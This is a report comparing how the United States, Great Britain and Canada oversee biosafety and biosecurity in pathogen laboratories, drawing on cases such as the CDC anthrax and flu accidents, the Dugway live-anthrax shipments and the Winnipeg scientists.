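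These numbers show that people kept reporting losses after Butler's prosecution. They don't measure how many people kept quiet, or include a comparable count from before his arrest. But they suggest that the system depends heavily on people reporting a loss before they know what happened. If everyone had waited until they were sure, the government would have received very few of those 88 reports. By his later account, Butler's report was also a false alarm.

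The evidence that fear keeps people from reporting lapses is mostly testimony. A laboratory supervisor told Hoover in 2002 that other workers had said they might not report future lapses "because of fallout from this episode". This was before Butler's arrest, at an institute that disciplined nobody for safety violations. In a 2009 survey described in *Pathogen security*, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate select agents, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. That worry could plausibly discourage reporting, but the survey did not measure whether it had.

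### Did they slow research?

There is more data on research output, but it is hard to interpret. In a 2010 study summarized in *Pathogen security*, Dias and colleagues counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law. The number of papers per year rose, but the number per million dollars of funding fell. For comparison, they looked at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the select agent rules don't cover.

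| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the *Klebsiella* figure reflects costs that rose across microbiology, dividing by it leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Security rules probably account for some of that, but nobody can tell how much. *Pathogen security* points out that the study did not adjust for the kind of research being done or for the rising cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. A sudden increase in funding could also lower the number of papers per dollar without any new rules, because new teams take years to publish. CDC has an interest in defending rules it enforces, but these objections are fair.

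Surveys give more direct, if modest, evidence of the burden. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades.

Less evidence supports the common claim that the rules drove scientists out of the field. AAAS reported in 2010 that many researchers had abandoned work on listed pathogens, but gave no number and said only that cost and paperwork "may" have been the reason. Dias and colleagues found that new scientists had entered the field after the laws passed, although many did not stay. The count of institutions that gave up their select agents instead of registering, roughly 200, is firmer, but it doesn't show how much research they had been doing.

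### Screening the people with access

The FBI's database checks on people seeking access to select agents would probably have missed whatever was in Ivins's psychiatric file. A personnel reliability program is meant to catch what those checks miss by having the institution assess whether a person is fit to work with dangerous agents, both before granting access and for as long as the person has it.

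A 2009 National Academies report on select agent research listed the kinds of insider a security program might have to catch, including people acting from ideology or for money, people under pressure from others, and people in a personal crisis that impaired their judgment. Some insiders might help a terrorist without realizing it.

According to PBS's *Secret Reports With Security Spotty Many Had Access to Anthrax*, Army auditors found that Fort Detrick had no standard minimum protection for its pathogens like that for nuclear and chemical weapons. A regulation on hazardous biological substances had existed for 22 years, but two of the three laboratories there didn't know about it, and the third ignored it as outdated. In 2003 the Army began a program it calls "biological surety", which included medical, mental health and behavioral screening and covers safe handling as well as theft and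 misuse.

Civilian laboratories followed more slowly. In 2010 President Obama ordered the government to identify the select agents that posed the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, and officials chose 13, including anthrax bacteria, as "Tier 1" agents. Regulations issued in 2012 require laboratories to assess staff before giving them access to these agents and to keep assessing them afterward. Laboratories must also give staff a way to report problems in themselves and in colleagues. Each laboratory's security plan must explain how the official in charge of select agents will share relevant information with safety and security staff.

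Screening of this kind will mostly flag innocent people. At the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people had approval to handle select agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that two of them were dangerous and that a screening program caught both but also wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. It would flag about 260 harmless people. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a quiet conversation, but not if it usually ends a career.

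Universities have particular trouble with such programs. AAAS noted that privacy and antidiscrimination laws limit what they can learn about a job applicant from former employers. Graduate students usually try several laboratories for a few months each before choosing one, which leaves little time for a long check. According to The Washington Times (2011), the panel that studied Ivins's records wanted employers to examine medical records more thoroughly and to require people to consent to the release of those records to get a security clearance. That might catch someone like Ivins, but it might also discourage depressed researchers from seeing a psychiatrist.

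Colleagues may be better than databases at detecting trouble, but they will speak up only if they trust how their concerns will be handled. AAAS describes an animal-rights activist who dressed as a researcher and tried to get into an animal laboratory. The attempt failed after an employee noticed the visitor's jewelry, which the university did not allow there.

### When honest people hide accidents

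An institution can decide who sees a safety report separately from whether to punish the person who made it, so the Ivins and Butler cases don't force a choice between sending every report straight to the police and sending none. It could, for example, promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, while letting security staff see the report and follow up signs of theft, concealment or lying. As Butler's case shows, a university's promise can't bind federal prosecutors, and it would give little protection if investigators could use a report to start looking into unrelated matters. AI companies faced their own disputes over disclosure in 2026.

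The two aims also depend on each other. In hindsight, the most suspicious thing about Ivins's swabbing was that he hid it. But he said he feared the alarm a report would cause, and other workers at the institute said they might keep quiet too. When many honest people hide their accidents, a guilty person who keeps quiet doesn't stand out. Security staff therefore also have a reason to want people to feel safe reporting mistakes.

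## The Select Agent Program and the laboratory accidents of 2014 and 2015

Congress created the Select Agent Program to guard against terrorism, but the program's inspectors check both biosafety and biosecurity. Its record therefore shows what can happen when one body does both jobs. In 2014 and 2015, four accidents at federal laboratories raised doubts about how well the program handled safety. When GAO studied the program in 2017, many of the experts it consulted questioned whether security should still come before safety.

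### Anthrax and bird flu at CDC

On June 5, 2014, a scientist in CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta began testing a faster way to identify anthrax bacteria, using a machine that recognizes bacteria by their proteins. The scientist needed to kill the bacteria before the work moved from a biosafety level 3 laboratory to level 2 laboratories, which have weaker containment.

According to CDC (2014), the scientist borrowed a chemical treatment from colleagues who worked on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax bacteria form spores, dormant cells that can survive harsh chemicals, which makes them harder to kill. The scientist treated the samples, spread a little of each on a plate of nutrients to see whether anything would grow, and waited 24 hours instead of the 48 that a colleague had recommended. Nothing grew, and the samples went to the level 2 laboratories.

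The scientist meant to sterilize the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the sterilizer door and put them back in the incubator. On June 13 a colleague found anthrax growing on one of them. CDC acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the scientist had destroyed the plates as planned.

In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, his testimony to Congress as CDC's director, Frieden said the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. None became ill. Exposure was very unlikely, because the samples that left containment had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, while the sample that grew bacteria had spent only ten minutes. In later tests, only four colonies grew from 50,000 spores treated for a day.

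CDC put most of the blame on the lack of a written plan approved by senior scientists. The same laboratory had been warned in 2006, when it sent out anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead. It responded with stricter procedures for DNA samples but had no equivalent procedure for proteins, which the 2014 experiment used.

A list of dangerous agents and approved people could not have caught this mistake. Anthrax was already on the list, and nobody was trying to steal it. Once the staff believed the bacteria were dead, they stopped treating the samples as a select agent. A rule requiring laboratories to prove that their killing methods work might have caught the mistake, and the government added such requirements in January 2017.

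After the accident, security card-key logs and video helped CDC work out who might have been exposed. But some staff were harder to trace because they had followed colleagues through secured doors without swiping their own cards.

Entry records also helped explain an accident at a CDC influenza laboratory that January. A scientist there had worked in a single morning with H9N2, a bird flu that is usually mild in poultry, and H5N1, a much more dangerous one. The proper procedure would have taken at least 90 minutes, including half an hour to decontaminate the safety cabinet between viruses. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) shows that the scientist left 51 minutes after last opening the freezer, and had to shower and change in that time. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. CDC concluded that some H5N1 had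 probably got into the H9N2 during this work.

In March, CDC sent some of the H9N2 to an Agriculture Department poultry laboratory in Georgia. Chickens there died, which was not expected from H9N2, and on May 23 the laboratory told CDC that the sample contained H5N1. The CDC team leader did not at first tell senior managers, because both laboratories had handled the virus under strict containment and the leader did not think the incident counted as a "release". CDC's internal select agent office did not hear about it until July 9, 47 days after the poultry laboratory's report.

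H5N1 was a select agent, but the staff thought the tube contained H9N2, which was not on the list, and they followed the transfer rules for that virus. The list could have helped them catch the mistake only if somebody had tested the sample for other viruses before sending it, as CDC later recommended.

The reporting rules were also unclear. CDC found that the program's guidance did not tell laboratories to report an unauthorized transfer as a "release." CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review that Frieden ordered in 2015, found the term too broad. Laboratories used it both for a vial spilled inside a safety cabinet and for anthrax spores escaping into the neighborhood.

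### Forgotten smallpox and live anthrax shipments

On July 1, 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist preparing to move offices looked through 12 cardboard boxes in a cold-storage room on NIH's campus in Maryland. The boxes held 327 glass vials, six of them labeled as smallpox virus. After smallpox was eradicated, only two laboratories, one at CDC and one in Russia, were supposed to keep the virus.

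FDA (2016) dated the vials to roughly 1946 to 1964 but could not find out who made them or how they reached the room. The scientist had used the room since 1992, when it already held other people's things. CDC confirmed that the vials contained smallpox DNA, according to Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*.

This was a security failure as well as a safety failure, because anyone with access to the room could have taken the vials. The select agent rules covered smallpox, but the program relies on laboratories to register what they hold, so an inspector who checks vials against a laboratory's records would miss any that nobody recorded.

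FDA could have found the vials if it had searched all its storerooms when the rules took effect in 2003. It did not do so then or after smallpox was eradicated. Even a thorough search might have missed the vials. The virologist Peter Jahrling told Scientific American that "you could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it".

The largest of the four accidents came to light on May 22, 2015, when a commercial laboratory told the Pentagon that it had received live anthrax from a laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. The Dugway laboratory was supposed to have killed the spores with gamma radiation. By July, investigators had traced live samples to 86 laboratories. The final count, according to GAO, was 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. No known infections resulted.

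Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) quotes the Pentagon's finding that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly". The protocols were faulty. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that Dugway's tests failed to detect the spores that survived the radiation.

The Army also criticized Dugway's managers. It found that one former leader had played down earlier incidents, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*. But Federal News Network reported that the Army could not conclusively link poor management to the shipments. The Army noted that scientists in general did not know enough about how to kill anthrax spores reliably.

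Background checks and locked freezers would have made no difference at Dugway. Transfer rules for select agents also did little to help, because the staff believed they were shipping dead material. Only better science, or better testing by Dugway or its customers, could have caught the mistake earlier.

The Select Agent Program did not know how often laboratories failed to kill a pathogen completely. In 2016 GAO identified 21 such incidents since 2003. The program had initially identified only 10 of them, and its reporting forms included no question about the problem.

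No program inspector discovered any of the four accidents. One came to light because of a jammed door and another during an office move, and the laboratories that received the shipments discovered the other two. Inspections may have prevented other accidents that nobody heard about, but these four suggest that inspectors were poorly placed to notice mistakes that laboratory staff had missed.

### How GAO studied the program

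GAO conducted its study from July 2016 to October 2017. It reviewed laws, inspection checklists, inspection data and enforcement records, and interviewed program officials, inspectors and representatives of 18 of the 276 registered laboratories. It also held a two-day meeting of 18 experts, chosen with help from the National Academy of Sciences. The experts included specialists in biosafety, biosecurity, nuclear safety and aviation.

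This method was good for finding problems but not for measuring them. GAO warned that the 18 laboratories were not representative of the rest, and its assessment was qualitative. GAO found no conflicts of interest among the experts, but two of them worked for the British and Canadian regulators whose approaches it described as alternatives. These two may have been more inclined than most to think the American program put too much weight on security.

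GAO judged the program against five elements of effective oversight, which it had earlier used to study nuclear safety and the oil and gas industry.

| Element | What it requires | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The overseer is separate from the organizations it oversees | CDC and the Agriculture Department both owned laboratories that the program inspected |
| Ability to perform reviews | The overseer has the access and knowledge to check compliance | Inspectors could enter any registered laboratory, but might not examine its riskiest activities |
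| Technical expertise | The overseer has enough qualified staff | Most inspectors had advanced degrees, but staffing and training had gaps |
| Transparency | The people most affected can get key information | Security concerns limited what the program shared |
| Enforcement authority | The overseer has clear power to require compliance | The program had this power but used it inconsistently |

The problems with independence and enforcement had little to do with combining safety and security. CDC and the Agriculture Department had agreed that CDC would lead inspections of the department's laboratories, so that the department would not inspect itself. The department's inspectors still led at least three of these inspections because officials had overlooked the agreement. Between 2003 and 2016 the program suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 laboratories, only one of them federal. A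 regulator that dealt only with safety could have been just as reluctant to punish its own department.

### Counting vials

Many experts and laboratory representatives thought inspectors spent too much time counting vials and checking them against inventory records. Some representatives also complained about paperwork that did little to reduce risk, such as making sure a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another.

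The best argument against counting vials is that a thief needs only a small sample, as intelligence officials had also warned GAO. A single bacterium that divided every half hour would have more than a billion descendants after 15 hours. The experts said inventory checks would not reveal the theft of a small sample, since the vial would still be there at the next count. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the spores came from a flask that never went missing. AI models present the same problem, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place.

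Inventory counts can still reveal that somebody has taken or lost a whole vial. They also encourage laboratories to keep records, which help after an accident. The smallpox discovery supports doing more inventory work, provided that people search unregistered storerooms as well as recounting known freezers.

The amount of time inspectors spent counting is harder to defend. Some experts told GAO that the program had paid too little attention to whether laboratory procedures were safe and effective, and that this may have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. The program replied that checking those procedures was the laboratories' responsibility.

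More time for safety would have helped only if inspectors had used it well. An inspector watching Dugway's staff might have seen them follow every step of a bad protocol. To find the fault, the inspector would have had to ask for evidence that the radiation killed all the spores, and know enough to judge it. Asking CDC's anthrax laboratory for the same kind of evidence before its experiment could have exposed the problem there. But an inspector who visited only occasionally was unlikely to catch a flu researcher hurrying through one morning's work.

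### What does a record of no thefts prove?

No registered laboratory had reported a theft since reporting became mandatory in 2003, according to program officials and documents. Critics could take this to mean that inspectors were guarding against a threat that hardly existed, while supporters could reply that strict security had deterred thieves.

The record is consistent with both explanations, and also with the undetected theft of a sample, which the experts thought was possible.

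Fourteen years without a theft is a fairly short record for such a rare crime. If thefts happen at random, at a steady average rate of *r* per year, and laboratories notice all of them, the chance of seeing none in 14 years is e^(−14*r*). At a rate of one theft every five years, that chance is about 6%, so the record would be unusual but not extraordinary. If laboratories miss some thefts, the true rate could be higher. Even one theft every five years would be alarming if any of the thefts led to an attack.

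The argument from deterrence is also too general to justify vial counts, because locked doors, background checks and the threat of prison might deter thieves well enough with fewer counts. It would be more useful to know how often inspectors' counts found losses that laboratories had missed, or whether a tester could remove a harmless sample without anybody noticing.

But the accidents don't prove that safety deserved most of the inspectors' time either. None of the four is known to have made anybody ill, although accidents elsewhere had, including the *Brucella* infection at Texas A&M. The anthrax letters were deadlier, and a more capable attacker could kill far more people. A regulator might reasonably spend more time preventing a rare theft than preventing frequent small accidents. To decide this sensibly, it would need to estimate how much an hour of inspection reduces each risk. GAO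 found that the program had not formally assessed which laboratory activities were the most dangerous.

### Why safety came second

Senior Agriculture Department officials told GAO that the program had a mandate to focus on security and might neglect its original goals if it moved too far toward safety. The rules already made each laboratory responsible for writing and following its own safety plan, and the officials did not want to dictate practices that might not suit every laboratory.

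This is a fair description of the program's origins, but it doesn't settle what the program should do now. The rules also require laboratories to have safety plans to protect people from accidental exposure, and the program can enforce that requirement. If no other inspector checks whether the plans work, leaving them to the laboratories means relying on the same people who failed to notice the mistakes at Dugway and CDC.

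The officials also admitted that security was easier to inspect. An inspector can quickly see whether a door has a lock, but judging whether a scientist is handling a pathogen safely takes more time and expertise. A team under pressure to finish its checklist will tend to favor the easier job, even if nobody decides that safety matters less.

Staff shortages made the problem worse. The Agriculture Department had only 11 inspectors for the program in 2017, up from 7 two years earlier. Although the program was meant to cover both safety and security, for a time the department gave part of the safety work to a security specialist, who had the extra job of reviewing the ventilation systems that keep pathogens from escaping into the air outside. The department hired a facilities specialist in August 2017.

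Secrecy for the sake of security also hindered safety. The program did not tell the public or other laboratories where registered laboratories were, which agents they held, or the details of their violations. There are good reasons to keep some of this from thieves. But many laboratory representatives wanted to hear more about one another's accidents, and some said a workshop in December 2016 was their first chance to discuss their experiences with their counterparts.

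In 2006, the recipient of supposedly dead anthrax from CDC found live bacteria in it. The same thing happened nine years later with a shipment from Dugway. A detailed account of the CDC accident might have prompted Dugway to test its own samples more carefully. The program could have described the faulty method without revealing where anyone kept live anthrax.

A joint team can neglect one of its two risks, especially if its founders cared mostly about the other and its staff find the other easier to check. GAO did not compare joint and separate teams at similar American laboratories, so we can't conclude that a separate safety team would have done better. A separate team with few inspectors and no power over federal laboratories might have missed the same mistakes.

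### What changed after 2017

GAO made 11 recommendations, and both departments agreed to all of them. By September 2020 GAO had recorded every one as implemented.

Several of these changes made the program more independent. A new procedure required CDC and the Agriculture Department's inspection service to lead inspections of each other's laboratories. The program also commissioned an outside review of its structure, which led to eight further recommendations in 2019. It introduced joint training for new and experienced inspectors and agreed to tell laboratories about common violations, equipment failures and good practices.

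The program made less progress on the change most relevant to the balance between safety and security. GAO had asked it to identify which laboratory activities carried the highest risks and direct its inspections toward them. The program instead scored whole laboratories, using their size, the agents they held and their past violations. These scores can help it decide which laboratories to visit most often, but not whether inspectors should count vials or examine the method for killing anthrax.

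Federal departments also made their own changes. The FDA now requires departing scientists to hand over or destroy their hazardous materials, and makes one person responsible for each storage unit. In 2017 the Defense Department began tracking material from select agents it had killed, which addresses the gap at Dugway.

Laboratories that handle only unlisted pathogens still get less attention from senior officials. GAO recommended that the Defense Department send those officials the inspection results from these laboratories. The department agreed at first but left the results with each laboratory's commander or director, and GAO closed the recommendation in 2021 as not implemented.

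GAO's follow-up on the Select Agent Program gives no figures for how inspectors now divide their time between safety and security. CDC and the Agriculture Department still run the program together, because Congress has not created the proposed single agency.

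## Two regulators in Great Britain, one in Canada

Laboratory security in the United States developed in response to terrorism, while Britain and Canada began regulating laboratories after disease outbreaks. In Great Britain, one agency regulates safety and counter-terrorism police oversee security. In Canada, a single center in the public health agency does both. GAO described the two systems in its 2017 study of the Select Agent Program, relying largely on interviews with the officials who run them, but did not measure which design leads to fewer accidents or thefts.

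### Britain's safety regulator

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She probably caught it from a research laboratory in the building where she worked, and she died the next month. That year the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, began overseeing laboratories that work with pathogens.

HSE covers hazardous pathogens whether or not terrorists might seek them. In July 2017 Great Britain had 434 registered high-containment laboratories. HSE inspects those at the British equivalent of biosafety level 4 at least once a year. It can't visit every level 3 laboratory that often, so it prioritizes them by the pathogens they hold, what staff do with them, and how bad an accident could be. A complex that studies several livestock diseases may get more visits than a diagnostic laboratory that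 destroys its samples after testing.

HSE is also more independent than the Select Agent Program. It reports to the Department for Work and Pensions, has trade unionists on its board, and runs none of the laboratories it inspects. Britain could have kept this independence if it had made HSE responsible for security too.

### The security law of 2001

Parliament passed the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* three months after the September 11 attacks. Part 7 deals with the pathogens and toxins listed in Schedule 5. Under the text in force in 2006, a minister could add a pathogen or toxin to the list only if satisfied that terrorists could use it to endanger life or seriously harm human health.

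Laboratories must tell the government if they hold anything on the list, and ProtectUK, the police's counter-terrorism advice service, warns that failing to do so is a crime. The official notes to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* explain that the police can impose reasonable security requirements and ask who has access to the listed material. A minister can also deny a named person access to the material or the building that holds it.

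The National Counter Terrorism Security Office coordinates this work, and specialist advisers in local police forces carry out the inspections. According to GAO, they visit less often than HSE does and have no set schedule.

### How the two regulators work together

British officials told GAO that the safety and security regulators work closely together. HSE shares information about regulated pathogens with the security office, trains the police advisers who inspect laboratories, and joins them on inspections when necessary.

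The training is a sensible response to the main weakness of using police officers, which is that few know how a laboratory works. But GAO doesn't mention any matching security training for HSE inspectors. An inspector who came across something like Bruce Ivins's secret swabbing would need to recognize that it might interest the police as well as the safety office. Joint inspections won't help much if someone has to suspect a security problem before requesting one.

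Universities also link safety and security internally. The University of Manchester's *Schedule 5 pathogens and toxins* tells researchers that the counter-terrorism office must know before they acquire, store or use anything on the list. Researchers start the process by contacting the university's biological safety adviser, so the person who knows most about the experiment's safety hears about it before the security officials do. Guidance from the University of Cambridge requires consultation with the fire safety unit about physical security measures, so that a new lock or barrier doesn't block an escape route.

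Each university has a strong reason to make these links work, because the same rooms have to satisfy both regulators. Neither document shows how well the links work in practice.

### What changed after the foot-and-mouth leak

In August 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in Surrey, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The disease is devastating for livestock but rarely affects people. At the time DEFRA, the environment and agriculture department, oversaw work on animal pathogens, while HSE oversaw work on human ones.

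The government rewrote the rules on animal pathogens to bring them closer to those for human pathogens and genetically modified organisms. In 2008 it moved inspection and oversight to HSE. DEFRA kept issuing licenses until 2015, when HSE took over licensing too. DEFRA still makes policy on animal pathogens. Officials and laboratory representatives told GAO that the change strengthened oversight and gave laboratories a single agency to deal with.

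This was a merger within biosafety. HSE inspectors already knew how to check drains, air filters and protective clothing, and most of that knowledge applies whether a virus infects cows or people. Giving them the security work would have been harder, because it involves judging whether someone might steal a pathogen or be working for somebody else.

The police remained responsible for security. According to *The Security of Animal Pathogens (Exceptions to Dangerous Substances) Regulations 2007*, an order of the same year extended the security duties in the 2001 act to laboratories that hold certain animal pathogens. Both regulators therefore covered human and animal diseases, but one still handled safety and the other security.

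### Canada's single center

During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Canadian officials discovered that no law required laboratories to report whether they were working with SARS samples. The officials could not work out how many laboratories might be a source of infection. Canada created its Public Health Agency the following year, partly because of the outbreak.

Canada's Parliament passed the *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), whose full title calls it an act "to promote safety and security". The Canada Gazette's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2014) explains that only some of the act's provisions took effect at first, as a stopgap while officials developed the full program. The act came fully into force on December 1, 2015.

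The agency's Centre for Biosecurity enforces it. With some exemptions, anyone who works with a human pathogen that needs level 2 precautions or above must have a license. In 2017 this requirement covered thousands of pathogens, compared with the 66 agents and toxins on the American select agent list. In 2013 the center also took over responsibility for a group of animal pathogens from the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which still handles foreign and emerging animal diseases.

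The private American company in the earlier example grew hantavirus without any federal agency having to inspect its containment. In Canada it would need a license from the center, and in Britain HSE would regulate it. Canada has one regulator and Britain has two, but both avoid the gap in American oversight because they base their safety rules on how dangerous a pathogen is, not on whether it appears on a security list.

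Canada has a shorter list of "security-sensitive biological agents." Anyone with unsupervised access to these agents needs a security clearance, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *What we heard*. The agency's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* (2019) lists 986 licenses and 439 active clearances in March 2019.

The center covers so many laboratories that it rarely inspects some of them. According to an internal audit by the Public Health Agency of Canada (2019), it met its targets of inspecting the highest-risk laboratories every year and the next group every three years. But in 2017–18 it inspected only 45 of the 885 license holders in the lowest-risk group it regulates. At that rate, it would take about 20 years to visit all of them once.

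The audit also describes considerable separation inside this supposedly merged body. Two of the center's four offices dealt mainly with biosafety, and a separate Office of Pathogen Security handled clearances and laboratory biosecurity. The head of the center decided whether to issue a clearance, but a security division in another department, Health Canada, processed the application. In 2017–18 that division met its target of 80 business days for only 45% of clearances.

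Canada has one law and one head of regulation but several teams, and the center depends on outsiders for some of its security work. Merging the regulators did not remove the need to pass files between offices.

### The two scientists in Winnipeg

The Public Health Agency also runs the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, the country's only level 4 laboratory for human diseases. Xiangguo Qiu, a scientist there, shared a national innovation award in 2018 for helping to discover an Ebola treatment. Her husband, Keding Cheng, was also a biologist there. Both were Canadian citizens who had come from China.

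According to *The Nexus Between Science and National Security in Canada* (2024), a report by a House of Commons committee on relations with China, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) briefed the agency's security staff in August 2018 on foreign interference and on the signs that an employee might be a threat. The agency then gave CSIS the names of Qiu and Cheng.

More warnings followed that autumn. In September the agency learned that a Chinese patent listed Qiu as an inventor and might contain information from the laboratory. In October a visiting researcher who worked under her tried to leave with ten tubes in two bags, saying they were for the University of Manitoba. Later that month Cheng and another visitor tried to leave with two foam containers that Cheng said were empty. A guard noticed that more visitors were moving around without the required escorts.

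The agency hired a private company, Presidia Security Consulting, to look into the allegations. On March 23, 2019, Presidia recommended a formal investigation. Eight days later the laboratory sent live Ebola and Henipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Qiu was the laboratory's main contact with the institute. In May the agency told the federal police, the RCMP, about possible breaches of policy. On July 5 officers escorted the couple out of the laboratory, and the agency told them to stay at home on full pay.

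In 2020 CSIS concluded that Qiu had lied about her links with Chinese institutions and had let at least two employees of one such institution into the laboratory. It said she had disclosed sensitive information or might do so. It judged that Cheng might also disclose such information if he returned to work. Both scientists filed grievances saying the process had been unfair. The agency rejected the grievances, and it dismissed the couple in January 2021.

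The public learned most of this only in February 2024. Parliament had issued four orders for the documents in 2021, but the government resisted them and took the Speaker of the House to court. A panel of arbiters eventually decided what to release. The RCMP was still investigating in 2024, and the findings against the scientists come from the agency and CSIS, not from a criminal trial.

### Who was responsible for what?

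The Centre for Biosecurity had only a small part in the Winnipeg case, so the case doesn't prove that one regulator can't manage both safety and security. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Question Period Note* explains that the agency screens employees as their employer, under a government-wide security policy. The clearance that CSIS reviewed in Qiu's case was a government "secret" clearance, which is separate from the clearances the center issues under the 2009 act.

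| Body | Its job | Its part in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Biosecurity | License and inspect laboratories; clear people for sensitive pathogens | Regulated the laboratory and inspected it every year |
| National Microbiology Laboratory | Supervise visitors, shipments and research partnerships | Admitted the visitors and shipped the viruses |
| Public Health Agency, as employer | Screen staff and investigate breaches of policy | Reported the scientists to CSIS, hired Presidia and dismissed the couple |
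| CSIS | Assess threats to national security | Briefed the agency and assessed both scientists |
| RCMP | Investigate possible crimes | Escorted the scientists out and began an inquiry |

The exchange between CSIS and the agency worked well at first, because the August briefing prompted the agency to name the two scientists. But the couple kept full access for more than ten months afterward, including 104 days after Presidia's report. Senior officials told the committee that the allegations had initially looked like administrative matters and that the national security threat became clear only later.

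That explanation is plausible, because each incident could have been a minor breach of the rules. A visitor without an escort might be a spy, or the host might have been busy. Ivins's swabbing at Fort Detrick was similarly ambiguous. But security staff in Winnipeg learned of several such incidents within a few months.

Witnesses disagreed about whether the delay was too long. Richard Fadden, a former director of CSIS, thought the agency should have restricted the scientists' access earlier. Matthew Gilmour, who ran the laboratory at the time, said he had not considered it insecure because neither CSIS nor the agency had told him to remove the scientists. The director of CSIS said his colleagues thought the process had been fairly quick.

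Fadden has the better argument. The agency was right to want evidence before ending two careers, especially when other scientists of Chinese origin might come under suspicion as a result. But it could have limited the couple's access without deciding whether they were guilty. It did almost exactly that in July, when it sent them home on full pay. Employment law might have made this harder earlier, as Fadden acknowledged, but the committee's account doesn't show it was impossible.

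Under the British system, a minister can respond to this kind of situation by barring a named person from listed pathogens. That power might not have helped, because the Canadian agency could already restrict its own employees' access, and a British minister would also need somebody to pass on the suspicions and recommend acting on them.

### The shipment to Wuhan

The virus shipment shows more clearly how a law can cover both safety and security and still require mainly safety checks. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) states that all the documents required under the 2009 act were in place. The laboratory had to obtain proof that the recipient could contain the viruses safely, in the form of a laboratory certificate, an import permit, or a letter from the recipient's director or biosafety officer. The paperwork also included forms for approving the transfer and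 transporting dangerous goods.

None of those documents required anyone to ask whether the recipient might misuse the viruses, or whether the Canadian scientist arranging the transfer had undisclosed ties to the recipient. A laboratory with excellent ventilation and well-trained staff could still be a bad partner for security reasons.

This doesn't mean the shipment was a theft or caused harm. The agency approved it, and laboratories need to exchange samples to develop tests and treatments. Gilmour told the committee that he had been concerned about sending viruses to a laboratory he didn't know, not about Qiu's involvement. Fadden said the shipment should not have happened. Heather Jeffrey, the agency's president when she testified, said that with hindsight the agency would have examined decisions about the scientists' work sooner.

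Officials in Britain and Canada had told GAO that good biosafety also addresses many biosecurity problems. Locked doors and careful records do help with both. But the Winnipeg allegations were mostly about undisclosed partnerships and the transfer of knowledge, which good containment does little to prevent.

### Independence and expertise

The center regulates the Winnipeg laboratory, which belongs to the center's own parent agency. The 2019 audit found that the two were structurally and financially independent, and that inspectors treated the laboratory as strictly as any other. But it also found that the center had no procedure for choosing an analyst free of conflicts of interest if the suspect in an investigation was a Winnipeg employee. Pathogens seized for testing had to go to an officially designated analyst, and all the analysts worked either at the Winnipeg laboratory or at the Food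 Inspection Agency's laboratory for foreign animal diseases.

The auditors presented their report in January 2019, while Presidia was looking into the allegations against Qiu and Cheng. The agency agreed to write the missing procedure. This weakness came from putting a regulator and a laboratory under one agency, and separating safety from security would not have fixed it.

A better argument against the Canadian design is the shortage of security knowledge. Reevely (2023), in *Major gaps in Canada's rules for high-security labs, federal experts warned*, obtained a presentation that two of the agency's senior officials, including the head of the Centre for Biosecurity, prepared for other government leaders in June 2022. They reported that the bodies overseeing laboratories lacked the expertise to monitor physical security and cybersecurity.

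The officials also found that the rules had been written as if only the federal government would run level 4 laboratories. Some security requirements came from policies that bind only government departments, so they applied in Winnipeg but would not apply to a university. By then the University of Saskatchewan was planning a level 4 laboratory, and another organization outside the federal government was considering one. The officials knew of 34 high-containment laboratories being planned, built or renovated, 31 of them outside direct federal control.

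Canada's system began with an outbreak, and its regulators turned out to be short of security skills. The Select Agent Program had the reverse problem, too little attention to safety. A single regulator probably needs to make a deliberate effort to hire people who know the risk it wasn't created to prevent. Britain gets its security expertise from the police, but then has to keep two organizations in touch.

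### Changes up to 2026

The Winnipeg laboratory has made its security much stricter since 2019. According to Public Safety Canada, it installed a new access control system, monitored visitor escorts more closely, and began checking the documents for infectious shipments more carefully. A new Science Security Committee reviews every new research partnership. Jeffrey told the parliamentary committee that a collaboration like the one with Wuhan would now go through two more layers of review.

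The committee wanted closer links between the laboratory and the intelligence service, but did not propose merging them. It recommended that the government study creating a liaison position between CSIS and the Public Health Agency to make sure scientists understood classified warnings. It also wanted the government to allow shipments of the most dangerous viruses only to laboratories in countries on a trusted list. Such a list would be simple to apply, but it would not help detect an untrustworthy employee in a trusted country.

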